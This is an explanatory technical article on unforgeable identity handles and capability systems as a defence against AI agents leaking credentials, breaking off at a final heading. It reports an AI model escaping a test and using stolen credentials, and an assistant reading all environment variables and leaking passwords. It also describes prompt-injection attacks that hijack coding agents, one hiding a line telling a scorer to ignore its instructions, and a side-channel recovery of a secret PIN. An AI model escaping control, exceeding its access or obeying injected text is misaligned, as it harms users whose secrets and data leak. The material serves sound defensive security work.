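# Unforgeable identity handles for AI agents

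## What a handle is and how it differs from a credential that can be copied

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading mail or editing files, and carries them out through tools. The services behind those tools require proof of who is calling and what the caller may do, usually a piece of text such as a password, an API key or an access token. Anyone who obtains the text can use it. An unforgeable identity handle is instead a reference that the agent can use but cannot make up. Trusted software, such as an operating-system kernel, a language runtime, or a separate process that keeps the secret, turns the reference into access. Someone who copies what the agent sees gets either nothing or a string that does not work for them.

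The idea of an unforgeable identity handle comes from operating systems research that began in the 1960s. Engineers returned to it in 2025 and 2026 because secrets are hard to keep safe inside an agent. No single product or standard goes by this name.

### How an agent works and how a secret leaves it

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The model responds with text that is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running the command `ls`. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop can repeat hundreds of times before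 the model produces a final answer. The user's next message starts the loop again, with the earlier history still in the prompt.

So the model only emits text, and the harness acts on some of it, for example by opening a file or a network connection. The harness also adds whatever a tool prints to the model context, the text that the model reads at each step, so a printed credential can leak. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, sampled 17,022 skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and scripts for agents, from a public marketplace and found credential leaks in 520. Debug messages accounted for 73.5% of the leaks that came from carelessness rather than malice. For example, a developer prints an API key to check that it has loaded. On an ordinary server the line ends up in a log, but an agent's harness feeds it to the model,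 which can then reveal the key in answer to a plain-language question.

Once a secret is in an agent's context, any of the agent's outputs can leak it. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) lists seven channels: the final answer, messages to other agents, the arguments of tool calls, the results of those calls, memory, logs, and generated files. A filter on the final answer covers only the first. An attacker can often get the agent to exfiltrate the secret, which means sending it to someone with no right to it.

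The best-known method is prompt injection, in which the model reads text containing an instruction and follows it as if it came from its user. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The model may comply. Databases once had a similar flaw, which programmers fixed by sending commands and data separately. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection, and advises designers to use deterministic software to limit what the system can do.

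An attacker may not need a hidden instruction to obtain an agent's credentials. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models synthetic account details and exposed them to phishing pages for fictional services. The user asked the agent either to log in at a given address or only to sort an inbox, and every model submitted account information to phishing pages in both settings. When the user had asked for a login, explicit guidance on checking addresses, together with a list of trusted domains, reduced leaks for most models. But the agents still held the passwords, so preventing leaks depended on their judgement about where to send them.

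A model can leak a secret even if it never repeats it. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN in the instructions of Qwen3-8B, a small model whose weights are public. They told the model not to reveal the PIN, then asked it for lists of ten random even numbers. The PIN's presence slightly shifts the probability of each number the model writes. An attacker with the weights can therefore try all 10,000 possible PINs in the same prompt and choose the one that makes the observed lists most probable. The researchers discarded every list that contained the PIN or a near copy of it, and from about 20 of the remaining lists they still recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly.

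This falls short of stealing a real API key. The attack needs the model's weights and a close approximation of the prompt, and a PIN is very short. The same method recovered only one of six PINs from a second model and none of six from a third. Still, the result suggests that even a good output filter may not make the context a safe place for secrets.

The obvious remedy is to keep the secret out of the context. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a test of Corvic Security Vault, a product built this way. The agent's code named a configured connection, and the authenticated call succeeded without the code ever holding a reusable credential. The test ran only in the authors' own account, so it shows little more than that the arrangement can work.

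### Bearer tokens, capabilities and ambient authority

Most credentials that agents use today are bearer tokens. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for them, defines a bearer token as one that every holder can use in the same ways. In its example, a client puts the token `mF_9.B5f-4.1JqM` after the word "Bearer" in the header of a web request and does not have to prove anything else.

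The definition of a bearer token includes tokens that are hard to forge. An issuer can sign a token so that a service detects any alteration, or issue an unguessable random string that points to a record on a server. Both measures stop an attacker from making a token, but not from copying one. A bearer token is serialised from the start, meaning that it exists as bytes or text that a program can store, send and restore elsewhere. It therefore works as well from an email or a log file as from the program that first received it.

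A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it in stated ways. Anyone can type a bare name, such as the Unix file path `/etc/passwd`, but typing it confers no right to the file. When a program asks for the file by that path, the kernel must check something else to decide whether to allow it, ordinarily the user account the program runs under. Access that a program has merely because of where or as whom it runs is called ambient authority. Chen and colleagues point out that agent skills commonly run with ambient authority, so an installed skill can access the environment variables, credential files and network of the machine it runs on. A skill for weather forecasts could read the user's cloud keys because it runs with the user's permissions.

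Ambient authority also makes confused deputies possible. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own legitimate access for someone else's purpose. Because the program does not have to name the grant it relies on, it uses the same access for an attacker's request as for the user's. Capabilities reduce the problem by making the program present a particular grant for each action, though a program that holds the wrong grant can still misuse it.

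### A worked example: the Unix file descriptor

Nearly every computer already contains the kind of handle that agent designers want. A Unix program that needs a file calls `open` with a path. The kernel checks the user's permissions and returns a small integer, the lowest number the process is not already using. Linux man-pages' *open(2)* calls this integer a file descriptor. Programs normally start with 0, 1 and 2 in use for input, output and error messages, so the first file a program opens usually gets 3.

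The number is an index into a table that the kernel keeps for each process. Entry 3 points to a record in a second, system-wide table, which holds the current position in the file and the flags that govern its use. To read from the file, the program passes 3 to the kernel, which follows the entry. Both tables are in kernel memory, where the program cannot edit them.

If the program prints the number 3 or emails it to an attacker, the attacker learns nothing useful. In the attacker's own process, 3 refers to whatever that process has open under that number, and if nothing is open there, the kernel returns an error. Guessing doesn't help either, because a program that tries every integer will reach only the files already in its own table.

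Access can still move between processes, but only through the kernel. One process can send a descriptor to another over a Unix socket, a local communication channel, using a message type named SCM_RIGHTS. According to Linux man-pages' *unix(7)* (2026), this duplicates the entry into the receiver's table, probably under a different number. Descriptor 3 in the sender might become 7 in the receiver, with both referring to the same open file. The call described in Linux man-pages' *pidfd_getfd* can also copy a descriptor out of another process without that process's help, provided the caller passes a permission check of the kind Linux applies to debuggers. The protection therefore depends on the kernel's rules about which processes may inspect others.

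A descriptor protects the reference to a file but not the file's contents, so a program that can read the file can also print what is in it. An ordinary Unix process also keeps its ambient authority alongside its descriptors, so it can still call `open` on any path its user can reach. Capsicum, a capability system in FreeBSD, removes this authority by cutting a process off from shared names such as file paths, which leaves it only the descriptors it already has or later receives.

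In an agent, the harness or a separate broker can do the kernel's job. The model writes a request to use item 3, and the software outside the model looks up item 3 in a table that the model cannot see. This works only if the agent's tools cannot reach the table either. An agent with an unrestricted command line, running under the same user account as its harness, may be able to read the harness's files or memory, in which case giving the model a number instead of the credential provides little protection.

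### Identity and authorisation

Identity concerns who is acting, and authorisation concerns what that party may do. A staff badge is evidence of identity, while a key to a room gives access to whoever has it. Unix sockets can carry both kinds of information. An SCM_CREDENTIALS message transmits the sender's process, user and group numbers after the kernel has checked them, so the receiver learns who is calling but must still decide what to allow. An SCM_RIGHTS message passes a file descriptor, which the receiver can use at once but which contains no evidence of who sent it.

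A plain grant of access is often enough, but when several agents hold the same one, the service cannot determine which of them deleted a record. An identity handle ties access to a particular agent, so the service can log which agent acted, revoke one agent's access without affecting the others', and reject a grant presented by anyone other than that agent.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes giving each agent a pair of cryptographic keys as its identity. A separate signed token names the agent and states the resource, the limits and the expiry date. A service that receives the token can check that the presenter is the named agent by asking it to sign a random string. The private key stays in a module outside the model's context, so the model cannot reveal it.

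### Three ways to resist copying

Designers have found three ways to make a copied handle useless, and each design in the following sections uses at least one.

The most thorough way to prevent copying is to give the handle no written form. In a suitably restricted programming language, a program can hold a reference to an object and call it, but the language offers no operation that turns the reference into bytes and back. Such a reference, called a live reference, exists only inside a running program or an open connection. A language model works only with text, so in practice it writes code that mentions a variable, say `calendar`, and the runtime connects that name to the live object. The name can leak without harm. The drawback is that the reference disappears when the program or connection ends. Anything that must survive a restart needs a saved reference, a serialised form from which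 the program can restore the live one, and someone might copy that saved form.

A context-bound handle can be written down but works only in the process or session that received it. A file descriptor number is the standard example. Such handles suit agents well because a model can read and write them like any other text. They depend on the kernel or broker reliably identifying which process or session is making a request, and they offer no protection against an attacker already inside that process or session.

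Neither method travels easily between organisations that share no kernel or broker. Key-bound tokens do. The client may send the token anywhere, but the token works only together with proof of a private key, and the key stays where it is. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *RFC 9449*, specify a widely applicable version called DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession:

1. The client creates a key pair and signs a short proof when it asks for a token.
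2. The issuer binds the token to the public half of the pair.
3. For each later request the client signs a fresh proof, which covers the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
4. The service checks the signature, and checks that the key is the one bound to the token.

If the private key is kept in storage that can sign with it but will not export it, a stolen token is useless by itself. Malicious code running inside the client can still request signatures, a threat that Fett and colleagues treat as out of scope. Such code can also create proofs with future dates and send them out with the token, unless the server requires each proof to include a recent value that the server chose. An agent whose model can request signatures at will is similarly exposed, because an injected instruction can cause the model to request them.

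### Four separate properties

Descriptions of these systems tend to conflate four separate properties: unforgeable, non-serialisable, non-delegable and revocable. A design can have any one of them and lack another.

A handle is unforgeable if only its rightful issuer can produce a valid one. A signed bearer token is unforgeable, but it is plain text, so anyone who steals a copy can use it. A handle is non-serialisable if nobody can turn it into bytes and restore it elsewhere. A file descriptor is non-serialisable because its number alone is not enough to restore access, but a process can still easily give another process the same access by sending a single message over a socket.

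Access is non-delegable if its holder cannot pass it to anyone else. Claims that access is non-delegable deserve some suspicion, because the holder can act as a proxy by making requests on an outsider's behalf and sending back the results. This is possible even with a DPoP token whose key cannot leave the device, and it gives the outsider much of the benefit of the access without the key. Preventing it requires confinement, meaning control over every channel between the holder and the outside, which no token or reference format can provide.

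A handle is revocable if someone can end the access early. A bearer token may be easier to revoke than a protected reference. When the token is a random string that points to a record on a server, the issuer can delete the record and every copy stops working. A file descriptor remains valid after someone deletes the file's path, so a process that already has the file open can keep reading it. Subramanian and Sengupta consider it extremely hard or even impossible to revoke signed tokens that a service checks without contacting the issuer. They suggest an online service that confirms whether a token is still valid. Each check then adds a network round trip, a delay they think is worth accepting in most cases.

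## How AI agents lost or misused credentials in 2025 and 2026

An agent that holds a bearer token can do harm by revealing it to a stranger or by using it for something its user never wanted. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) blame the usual practice of giving agents credentials through environment variables and local files, which lets agents both use and reveal them. A handle that nobody can copy prevents an agent from revealing a credential but not from misusing it, so how much such handles would help depends on how much of the damage so far came from copied secrets.

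*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), which proposes keys that agents can use but not read, collects five incidents from 2025 and 2026. Ganesan chose them because they had public analyses and illustrated different failures, so they don't show how common such failures are. Criminals carried out two of them, the Nx and Shai-Hulud attacks. The other three come mainly from security researchers testing products.

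### Secrets that someone copied

Ganesan does not include the plainest case. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that one of its researchers ran agents on a personal cloud server in March 2026. The researcher's app, written largely by AI, had a bug that silently disabled the login page and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its own experiments use models heavily and it had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

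A handle in place of the key would have limited the theft but not prevented it. The attacker could still have sent requests through the agent, and had also installed a login key on the server to keep access to it. But all the traffic would have had to pass through that server, so METR could have ended the theft by switching it off.

People buy stolen keys of this kind. According to the security company Bitsight, criminals sell an autonomous hacking tool that runs on other people's AI accounts (reported in Pogorelec, 2026, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*).

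The Nx attack exposed far more secrets. Nx is a build tool for software projects that is downloaded millions of times a week. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of it on npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. The malware collected GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys and other credentials from machines that installed one of these versions, and posted them in public GitHub repositories. GitGuardian (2025), a company that scans GitHub for leaked secrets, found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of these repositories. Its summary and Ganesan's both give 1,079 as the number of developer machines, which is probably close, but GitGuardian counted repositories.

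About half of the secrets still worked when GitGuardian checked them. GitHub quickly deleted most of the repositories, but this did not revoke the secrets that had been copied. On 28 August the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public. GitGuardian detected 82,901 secrets in 2,399 of these repositories, about 35 times as many secrets as in the first exposure. Of these, 11,168 were valid.

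The malware prompted any AI command-line assistant it found to search the machine for secrets and write an inventory of them. It targeted assistants on 366 machines, but only 95 produced the inventory. GitGuardian suggests that many assistants refused, some explicitly, though an assistant that failed to run would also have produced no inventory.

Ganesan attributes the Nx losses to tokens and keys on disk that any local program could read. The malware did not need to get anything out of an agent. Even if a developer's agent had used only handles, the malware would have taken any of the developer's own keys left in the usual files.

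Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm in 2025 and 2026, stole npm and GitHub tokens and used them to publish itself inside packages that its victims maintained. The attackers also sent secrets out of compromised repositories and made private repositories public, according to Datadog Security Labs. Tokens that work only on their owner's machine would have slowed the attack but might not have stopped it, since a worm already running on that machine could try to publish from there. Ganesan expects the proposed design to block the worm, but relies partly on a person approving each publication.

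Hackers planted malware in Microsoft's GitHub repositories to steal credentials from people who opened the code in AI tools such as Claude Code. Microsoft shut down more than 70 repositories, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users*.

In the cases researchers demonstrated, the agents themselves leaked the secrets. Many software projects run agents inside GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs when someone posts a comment or proposes a change. These agents read text that any stranger can write, and their environment often contains keys. The security engineer Aonan Guan, with help from Johns Hopkins University researchers, showed that attackers could use such text to hijack agents from three companies, an attack he named Comment and Control. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*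 lists the agents as Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

Guan obtained API keys or tokens in each case. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Anthropic paid a $100 reward, GitHub $500 and Google an undisclosed sum. None of them published a security advisory, so people running older versions had no warning.

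To look for the same weakness at scale, the team then built a tool that tests automated jobs, or workflows. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,174 workflows on GitHub that an outsider could hijack. It traces the Google flaw to a combination of conditions: a stranger's text reached the prompt, credentials were within reach while the agent ran, and the agent could obtain and disclose them. The credential leaked even though Google's workflow had labelled the outside text as untrusted and restricted the agent to a short list of commands. Vendors have since fixed many of the flaws.

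Fendley and colleagues' count of 4,174 successful attacks includes those in which the agent read or changed protected data, or sent requests to a connected service on the attacker's behalf, as well as those that leaked credentials. Removing the keys from the agent's environment would prevent the leaks, but an outsider could still attempt the other attacks.

OpenAI's Codex exposed access tokens through a more ordinary programming error. SecurityWeek reports that Codex did not properly clean some of the text it took from GitHub, which let researchers at the security company BeyondTrust retrieve tokens from Codex's container. The attack did not require manipulating the model. The tokens were short-lived, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026). This limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but an automated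 attack may need only minutes.

Ganesan groups the Codex flaw with others in which content from a repository bypassed an agent's trust prompts or escaped its sandbox, and attributes them all to safeguards that ran inside the agent, where such content could disable them. Escaping a sandbox is a step towards either kind of harm, so these cases do not fit neatly under one.

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers demonstrated thefts of API keys and GitHub tokens from automated set-ups of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) attributes the flaws more to the harnesses than to the models. The vendors had shipped similar default settings, so other organisations using the agents in automated workflows could have inherited the flaws.

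AI agents can also steal credentials. In July 2026, the model-hosting company Hugging Face found that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and gained access to some internal datasets and several service credentials (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) identifies the intruder as an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test and was using stolen credentials.

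Agents can leak secrets without an attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the computer's environment variables and leaked live passwords. The story seems to rest largely on the assistant's own admission, which is weak evidence. The mechanism is plausible, though, and similar to the leaks through debug messages that Chen and colleagues found in agent skills.

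### Access that the agent misused

In the GitHub case in Ganesan's collection, an agent leaked private data without any credential being stolen. GitHub publishes a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. The server is a program that offers GitHub's functions to the agent. In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the leak using repositories it had set up for the purpose. Claude 4 Opus had access to a user's public and private repositories. The user asked it to look at the open issues in the public one, where a stranger had posted an issue containing hidden instructions. Claude read the private repositories and put what it found into a public pull request, including the user's salary and plans to move to South America.

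GitHub's server received valid requests from an agent entitled to make them, and the token never leaked. The agent could have made the same requests with an unforgeable handle. Ganesan blames the token's broad access, which covered every repository the user could reach. Invariant Labs argue that GitHub cannot fix the problem alone by patching its server, and recommend limits such as one repository per session. Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs note that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

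Three months later, GitHub (2025) began scanning the data that agents send to and from public repositories through its MCP server, to block any that contains a secret. This can catch an agent pasting an access token into a public comment. A scanner for credentials would not have flagged the leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated, because a salary does not look like a token.

Willison (2026), a programmer who follows prompt injection closely, describes a July 2026 demonstration in which a malicious website got Claude to disclose a user's name, home city and employer through the pages Claude requested. Fetching a public web page requires no key, so there was no credential for a handle to protect. Anthropic said it already knew of the problem, and stopped Claude's web-fetching tool from following links found inside fetched pages.

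### What attackers ask for, and how many secrets are exposed

The best evidence on the balance between theft and misuse of agents' credentials comes from attackers' own instructions. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examined hidden text on GitHub addressed to AI agents and classed 43 cases as attacks. Of these, 44% tried to obtain the agent's secrets. Another 37% tried to make the agent use its existing access for an unrelated task, such as promoting a repository or adding a backdoor to a program. The remaining 19% tried to forge the agent's verdict, for example by making it approve something it was supposed to check. If no agent had held a secret that could leak, the attacks in the first group would have had nothing to steal.

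The sample is small and shows what attackers were trying to do, but not whether they succeeded. It also includes probes, because a victim cannot tell a successful probe from an attack. Attacks were rare compared with legitimate hidden text, which the study found in 1,519 cases where projects instructed or coordinated their own agents. A filter that rejected every hidden instruction would therefore interrupt a lot of normal work.

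The incidents themselves involve copied secrets more than misused access. The METR, Nx and Shai-Hulud attacks caused real losses, whereas both cases of misused access above were demonstrations. This may be partly because stolen secrets are easier to detect. A stolen key can leave a large bill or a public repository full of credentials, but misused access looks like the agent's ordinary activity. Ganesan points out that services often cannot distinguish an agent's actions from its user's.

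Many MCP servers rely on secrets that can be copied. Ganesan cites a 2025 Astrix Security analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which found that 88% require credentials and 53% rely on static API keys or personal access tokens. These typically keep working until someone replaces them. Only 8.5% of the servers use OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application limited access without giving it a password. OAuth does not prevent copying either, because it issues bearer tokens by default. The percentages are shares of servers and do not show how many people use each one.

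Ganesan cites GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, a survey of public GitHub that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets in 2025 and an 81% rise in leaked secrets for AI services. MCP configuration files, which tell an agent's software how to connect to its servers, contained 24,008 secrets, of which 2,117 (about 9%) were valid. The 28.65 million total covers all kinds of software, and the MCP figure is less than a thousandth of it. But an agent's credentials may also be stored elsewhere, and a survey of public repositories cannot count keys in environment variables and private files on developers' machines, which the Nx malware searched.

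## Object-capability systems: KeyKOS, E and Cap'n Proto

The secrets in those counts are all text. KeyKOS, an operating system that began running commercial applications in January 1983, gave programs access without giving them any text to leak. Its designers built it for a commercial computing service whose users might not trust one another. *Comparing capability systems*, a discussion among specialists, traces KeyKOS's line of capability systems from a 1965 design by Dennis and Van Horn to Capsicum.

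### How KeyKOS keeps keys apart from data

In KeyKOS, a capability is called a "key". *Security in KeyKOS* (Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, 1986) describes two kinds of storage: pages, which each hold 4,096 bytes of code or data, and nodes, which each have 16 slots for keys. Neither can hold the other's contents.

A program runs inside a domain, which is roughly what Unix calls a process. Each domain includes a node that holds the keys its program may use, but the program never handles the keys directly. It gives the kernel a slot number, such as 5, and the kernel uses the key in that slot to carry out the request, much as Unix does with a file descriptor.

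Messages between domains also keep keys and data separate. *KeyKOS Architecture* (Hardy, 1985) describes a message as a number, a string of up to 4,096 bytes and four keys. The kernel copies the bytes into the receiver's memory and the keys into the receiver's slots. A program that writes "slot 5" in the byte string sends only those characters, and the receiver's slot 5 may hold a different key from the sender's.

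A program cannot print a key or write it to a log, because nothing the program can read contains one. It cannot forge a key either, because the kernel never treats the contents of a page as a key, whatever bytes the program writes there.

Hardy lists one exception to the rule that only the kernel sees the bits of a key. An object called Keybits returns a string of bits that is always the same for the same key. KeyKOS used it only to sort lists of keys. A program with access to Keybits can therefore turn a key into bytes, but it cannot turn those bytes back into the key.

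A new domain has no ambient authority. It has no terminal or file directory unless someone gives it a key to one, and it doesn't inherit its creator's authority. The weather-forecasting skill could read its user's cloud credentials on an ordinary machine, but in KeyKOS it would need a key to them in one of its slots.

A key can also grant less than full access to its object. A read-only key to a node still lets the holder fetch a full-strength key from one of the node's slots and use it to change something further down. KeyKOS therefore has sense keys, which return a weakened version of every key fetched through them, so the holder can browse a whole tree of data without being able to alter any of it.

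File descriptors disappear when a process ends, but KeyKOS keys survive even a crash. Every few minutes the kernel writes all pages and nodes to disk, and after a failure it restarts from the last snapshot with the keys still in their slots, so programs never need to save keys themselves. This works because keys never leave the system, and the same kernel that wrote them to disk reads them back. People connecting from outside, however, logged in with an ordinary password, which connected their terminal to an object created for them.

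The protection depends on the code that enforces it, which Rajunas and colleagues put at 25,000 lines of assembler in the kernel and another 25,000 outside it. They estimate that a call from one domain to another took about 200 machine instructions, which they considered reasonable because the call also switched memory and access rights.

### The four ways to obtain a reference

E is a programming language that applies the same idea to objects inside a program, with the language runtime in place of the kernel. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, sets out all the ways in which one object can come to hold a reference to another. By convention, writers on the subject give objects and programs human names. Suppose that Bob ends up with a reference to Carol. There are four possible explanations:

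1. Initial conditions: Bob already had the reference when the system started.
2. Creation: Bob created Carol, and at that moment held the only reference to her.
3. Endowment: Alice, who had a reference to Carol, created Bob with that reference built in.
4. Introduction: Alice had references to both Bob and Carol, and sent Bob a message containing the one to Carol.

A program cannot get a reference to Carol by guessing it, looking her up by name or finding her in a file. If no reference connects two groups of objects in either direction, and no third party can reach both, they can never become connected. A designer can therefore draw the references as a graph and check whether an untrusted program could ever reach, say, the payroll records. If the graph shows no path to the records, the program can never reach them, though the graph may also show paths that the programs' actual behaviour rules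 out.

Most programming languages break at least one of these rules. C++ lets a program make up a reference by turning an integer into a pointer. Java and Smalltalk have global variables, where one object can store a reference that any other object can read. Miller describes a restricted form of Java, called Joe-E, that prevents this.

### Four models and seven properties

People who argue about capabilities often mean different things by the word. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes four models of access control. It starts from a table with a row for each program or user, a column for each resource, and the allowed actions in each cell.

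- Access control lists as columns: each resource keeps its own column, a list of who may use it. Ordinary file permissions work this way.
- Capabilities as rows: each program keeps its own row, a list of what it may use.
- Capabilities as keys: each resource has a lock, and a program must present a key that fits. The holder of a key can copy it for anyone.
- Object capabilities: a program holds references like those in KeyKOS and E, and can pass one on only along another reference.

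Miller and colleagues compare the models on seven properties, which they label A to G.

| Property | Lists as columns | Capabilities as rows | Capabilities as keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. No designation without authority: does naming a resource always bring the right to use it? | No | Unspecified | No | Yes |
| B. Dynamic subject creation: can a program create new programs with their own separate rights? | No, in practice | Yes, in practice | Yes | Yes |
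| C. Subject-aggregated authority management: does each program manage the rights it holds, rather than each resource's owner managing a list? | No, in practice | Yes, in practice | Yes | Yes |
| D. No ambient authority: must a program choose which right it is using? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| E. Composability of authorities: can a resource itself hold and use rights? | Unspecified | Unspecified | No | Yes |
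| F. Access-controlled delegation channels: must one program have access to another before it can pass a right to it? | Unspecified | Unspecified | No | Yes |
| G. Dynamic resource creation: can new resources appear while the system runs? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lists and rows can record exactly the same table, so many researchers thought them equivalent. They differ once the system starts to change. An access control list has to name the programs on it, and an administrator cannot keep naming processes that appear and vanish every second. In practice the lists name user accounts, and every program a user starts gets all of that user's rights. An agent harness that starts a fresh agent for each task has the same problem, because the lists name only the user and not the individual agents.

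Although all four models have property G, Miller and colleagues include it because a Unix mechanism confusingly named "POSIX capabilities" lacks it. That mechanism is a fixed set of flags, one of which lets a process change the owner of any file on the machine. The flag cannot be limited to a single file. Properties A and D matter mainly for confused deputies.

The keys model and the object-capability model are easy to confuse, because in both a program holds something unforgeable and must choose to use it. They differ on properties E and F. Someone with a door key can give a copy to anyone, but the holder of an object capability can pass it only to a program it can already reach, so whoever arranges the references also decides where access can spread. An API key belongs to the keys model. Shapiro (2020), in *Musing on the key metaphor*, calls the physical key a "troubled metaphor" for a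 capability and thinks people adopted it simply because everyone has keys.

### What Alice can send Bob as text

Suppose that Alice can read a calendar and Bob cannot. One channel carries text, but no references, from Alice to Bob. The access Alice can give Bob depends on the security model.

With access control lists, Alice can send Bob the calendar's file path, but the system will refuse Bob access because the calendar's list does not include him. If Alice owns the calendar, she may be able to add him. That change does not pass through the channel, so cutting the channel would not prevent it.

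When capabilities are rows of the table, the path is again only a name, and it helps Bob only if his row already contains the calendar. The model does not specify the rules that determine whether Alice can copy an entry from her row into Bob's. This is why Miller and colleagues object to drawing conclusions about capabilities from the table alone.

With capabilities as keys, Alice can send Bob the access itself. If the key is a string, she pastes it into the message, and Bob can then read the calendar just as she can. He can also forward the string to anyone else.

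With object capabilities, Bob gets no access to Alice's calendar when she sends him the word "calendar", the slot number of her reference or a full description of the object. She can still send him the appointments, because they are data, and if he can write back, she can look things up for him. But he gets only what she chooses to send, and nothing more once she stops.

The result holds even if nobody inspects the messages. Alice could encrypt her text or hide a pattern in her choice of words, but she would still be sending only bytes, and no sequence of bytes is a reference. This protection is much stronger than a filter that looks for secrets. Unlike the PIN that Bhardwaj and colleagues recovered, an object capability contains no secret that a model's output could reveal.

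The argument also applies to a language model. If a runtime holds the agent's references, no output of the model can carry one to an outsider. The argument fails if something that receives the text converts it into access. For example, a lookup service that returns the calendar to anyone who sends the right name makes that name a password. Some capability systems work this way by design. In Amoeba, a distributed operating system, a capability is a string of bits that a program can store and send like any other data. Miller and colleagues class such designs separately, as password capability systems.

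### Confinement and the KeyKOS factory

For years, researchers believed that capability systems could not confine a program, because a program that can use a capability can also give it away. This belief comes largely from a 1984 paper by Boebert. Miller and colleagues reconstruct its argument, which concerns a military system with two levels of secrecy. A program may read only at or below its own level and write only at or above it. The second rule, called the *-property, is meant to keep secrets from reaching lower levels.

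In Boebert's example, Alice works at the lower level and Bob at the higher one. Each level has a block of memory, which can be called Low and High. Alice has capabilities to read and write Low and to write High. Bob has capabilities to read and write High and to read Low. All of this obeys the rules, but the two can still break them:

1. Alice takes her capability to write Low and stores it in Low.
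2. Bob, who may read Low, reads the capability out and now holds it.
3. Bob reads a secret from High and uses the new capability to write it into Low, where Alice can read it.

The attack works if a program can store a capability wherever it can store data. KeyKOS prevents this because Low would be a page, and pages do not hold keys. More generally, step 1 fails if a designer issues separate permissions for moving data and moving capabilities, and gives nobody permission to move capabilities between levels. Miller and colleagues cite a formal proof that any capability system with these separate controls can enforce both confinement and the *-property.

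Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), answer Boebert's challenge with a few lines of E. The code creates an integer-only variable, an object that writes to it and an object that reads from it. The lower-level program gets the writer and the higher-level program gets the reader. Numbers can flow up through the variable but nothing can flow down, and an attempt to write a reference into it fails because a reference is not an integer. Boebert later described his paper as "no more than an offhand remark".

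Boebert's conclusion holds for systems in which capabilities are plain bit strings, although Miller and colleagues note that designers have found ways to fix some of those too. The dispute was about which systems should be called capability systems. A system that enforces confinement must control where references can go, which it cannot do if it can't distinguish references from data.

KeyKOS put confinement into practice with a mechanism called a factory, which creates new domains from a fixed program and a fixed set of keys. Rajunas and colleagues give the example of one company that owns a secret algorithm and another that owns secret data. The first wants to sell the use of its algorithm without letting anyone copy it. The second wants to run the algorithm on its data without letting the first company see the data. They can proceed as follows:

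1. The algorithm's owner builds a factory that contains the program, and gives the data's owner a key to the factory.
2. The data's owner passes that key to a factory of their own, which checks what keys the first factory would put into its products.
3. If any of those keys could carry information to the outside, the check fails. KeyKOS calls such a key a hole.
4. If the check succeeds, the data's owner has the factory make a new domain, using storage that belongs to the data's owner.
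5. The data's owner gets a key that can send the new domain requests but cannot examine its code.

For example, a dishonest factory might include a key to its owner's storage so that its products could copy the customer's data there. The check would find the key, and the factory would not be certified. Keys can only be in nodes, so the check can find them without anyone reading the program or deciding whether it looks malicious. It works equally well on a program that is honest but badly written. An agent skill downloaded from a marketplace could in principle go through a similar check, which would be more reliable than scanning its instructions for signs of bad intent.

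A factory cannot stop a confined program from leaking data through timing. For example, the program can keep a shared service busy or idle while an accomplice measures the service's response time. Rajunas and colleagues admit that such channels exist in KeyKOS, but say that other activity on the machine tends to obscure the signal. They suggest giving programs a simulated clock. A timing signal carries only bits, so it could leak the customer's data but not a key.

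A factory also confines only programs that the customer starts. Miller compares a confined program to a pocket calculator, which visibly has no wires running back to its manufacturer. If the manufacturer offers the calculator as a service on its own website, the customer cannot see what else it is connected to. Most agents today depend on a language model that runs on its developer's servers, and a factory on the user's machine could not confine that model.

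### Revocation by a forwarding object

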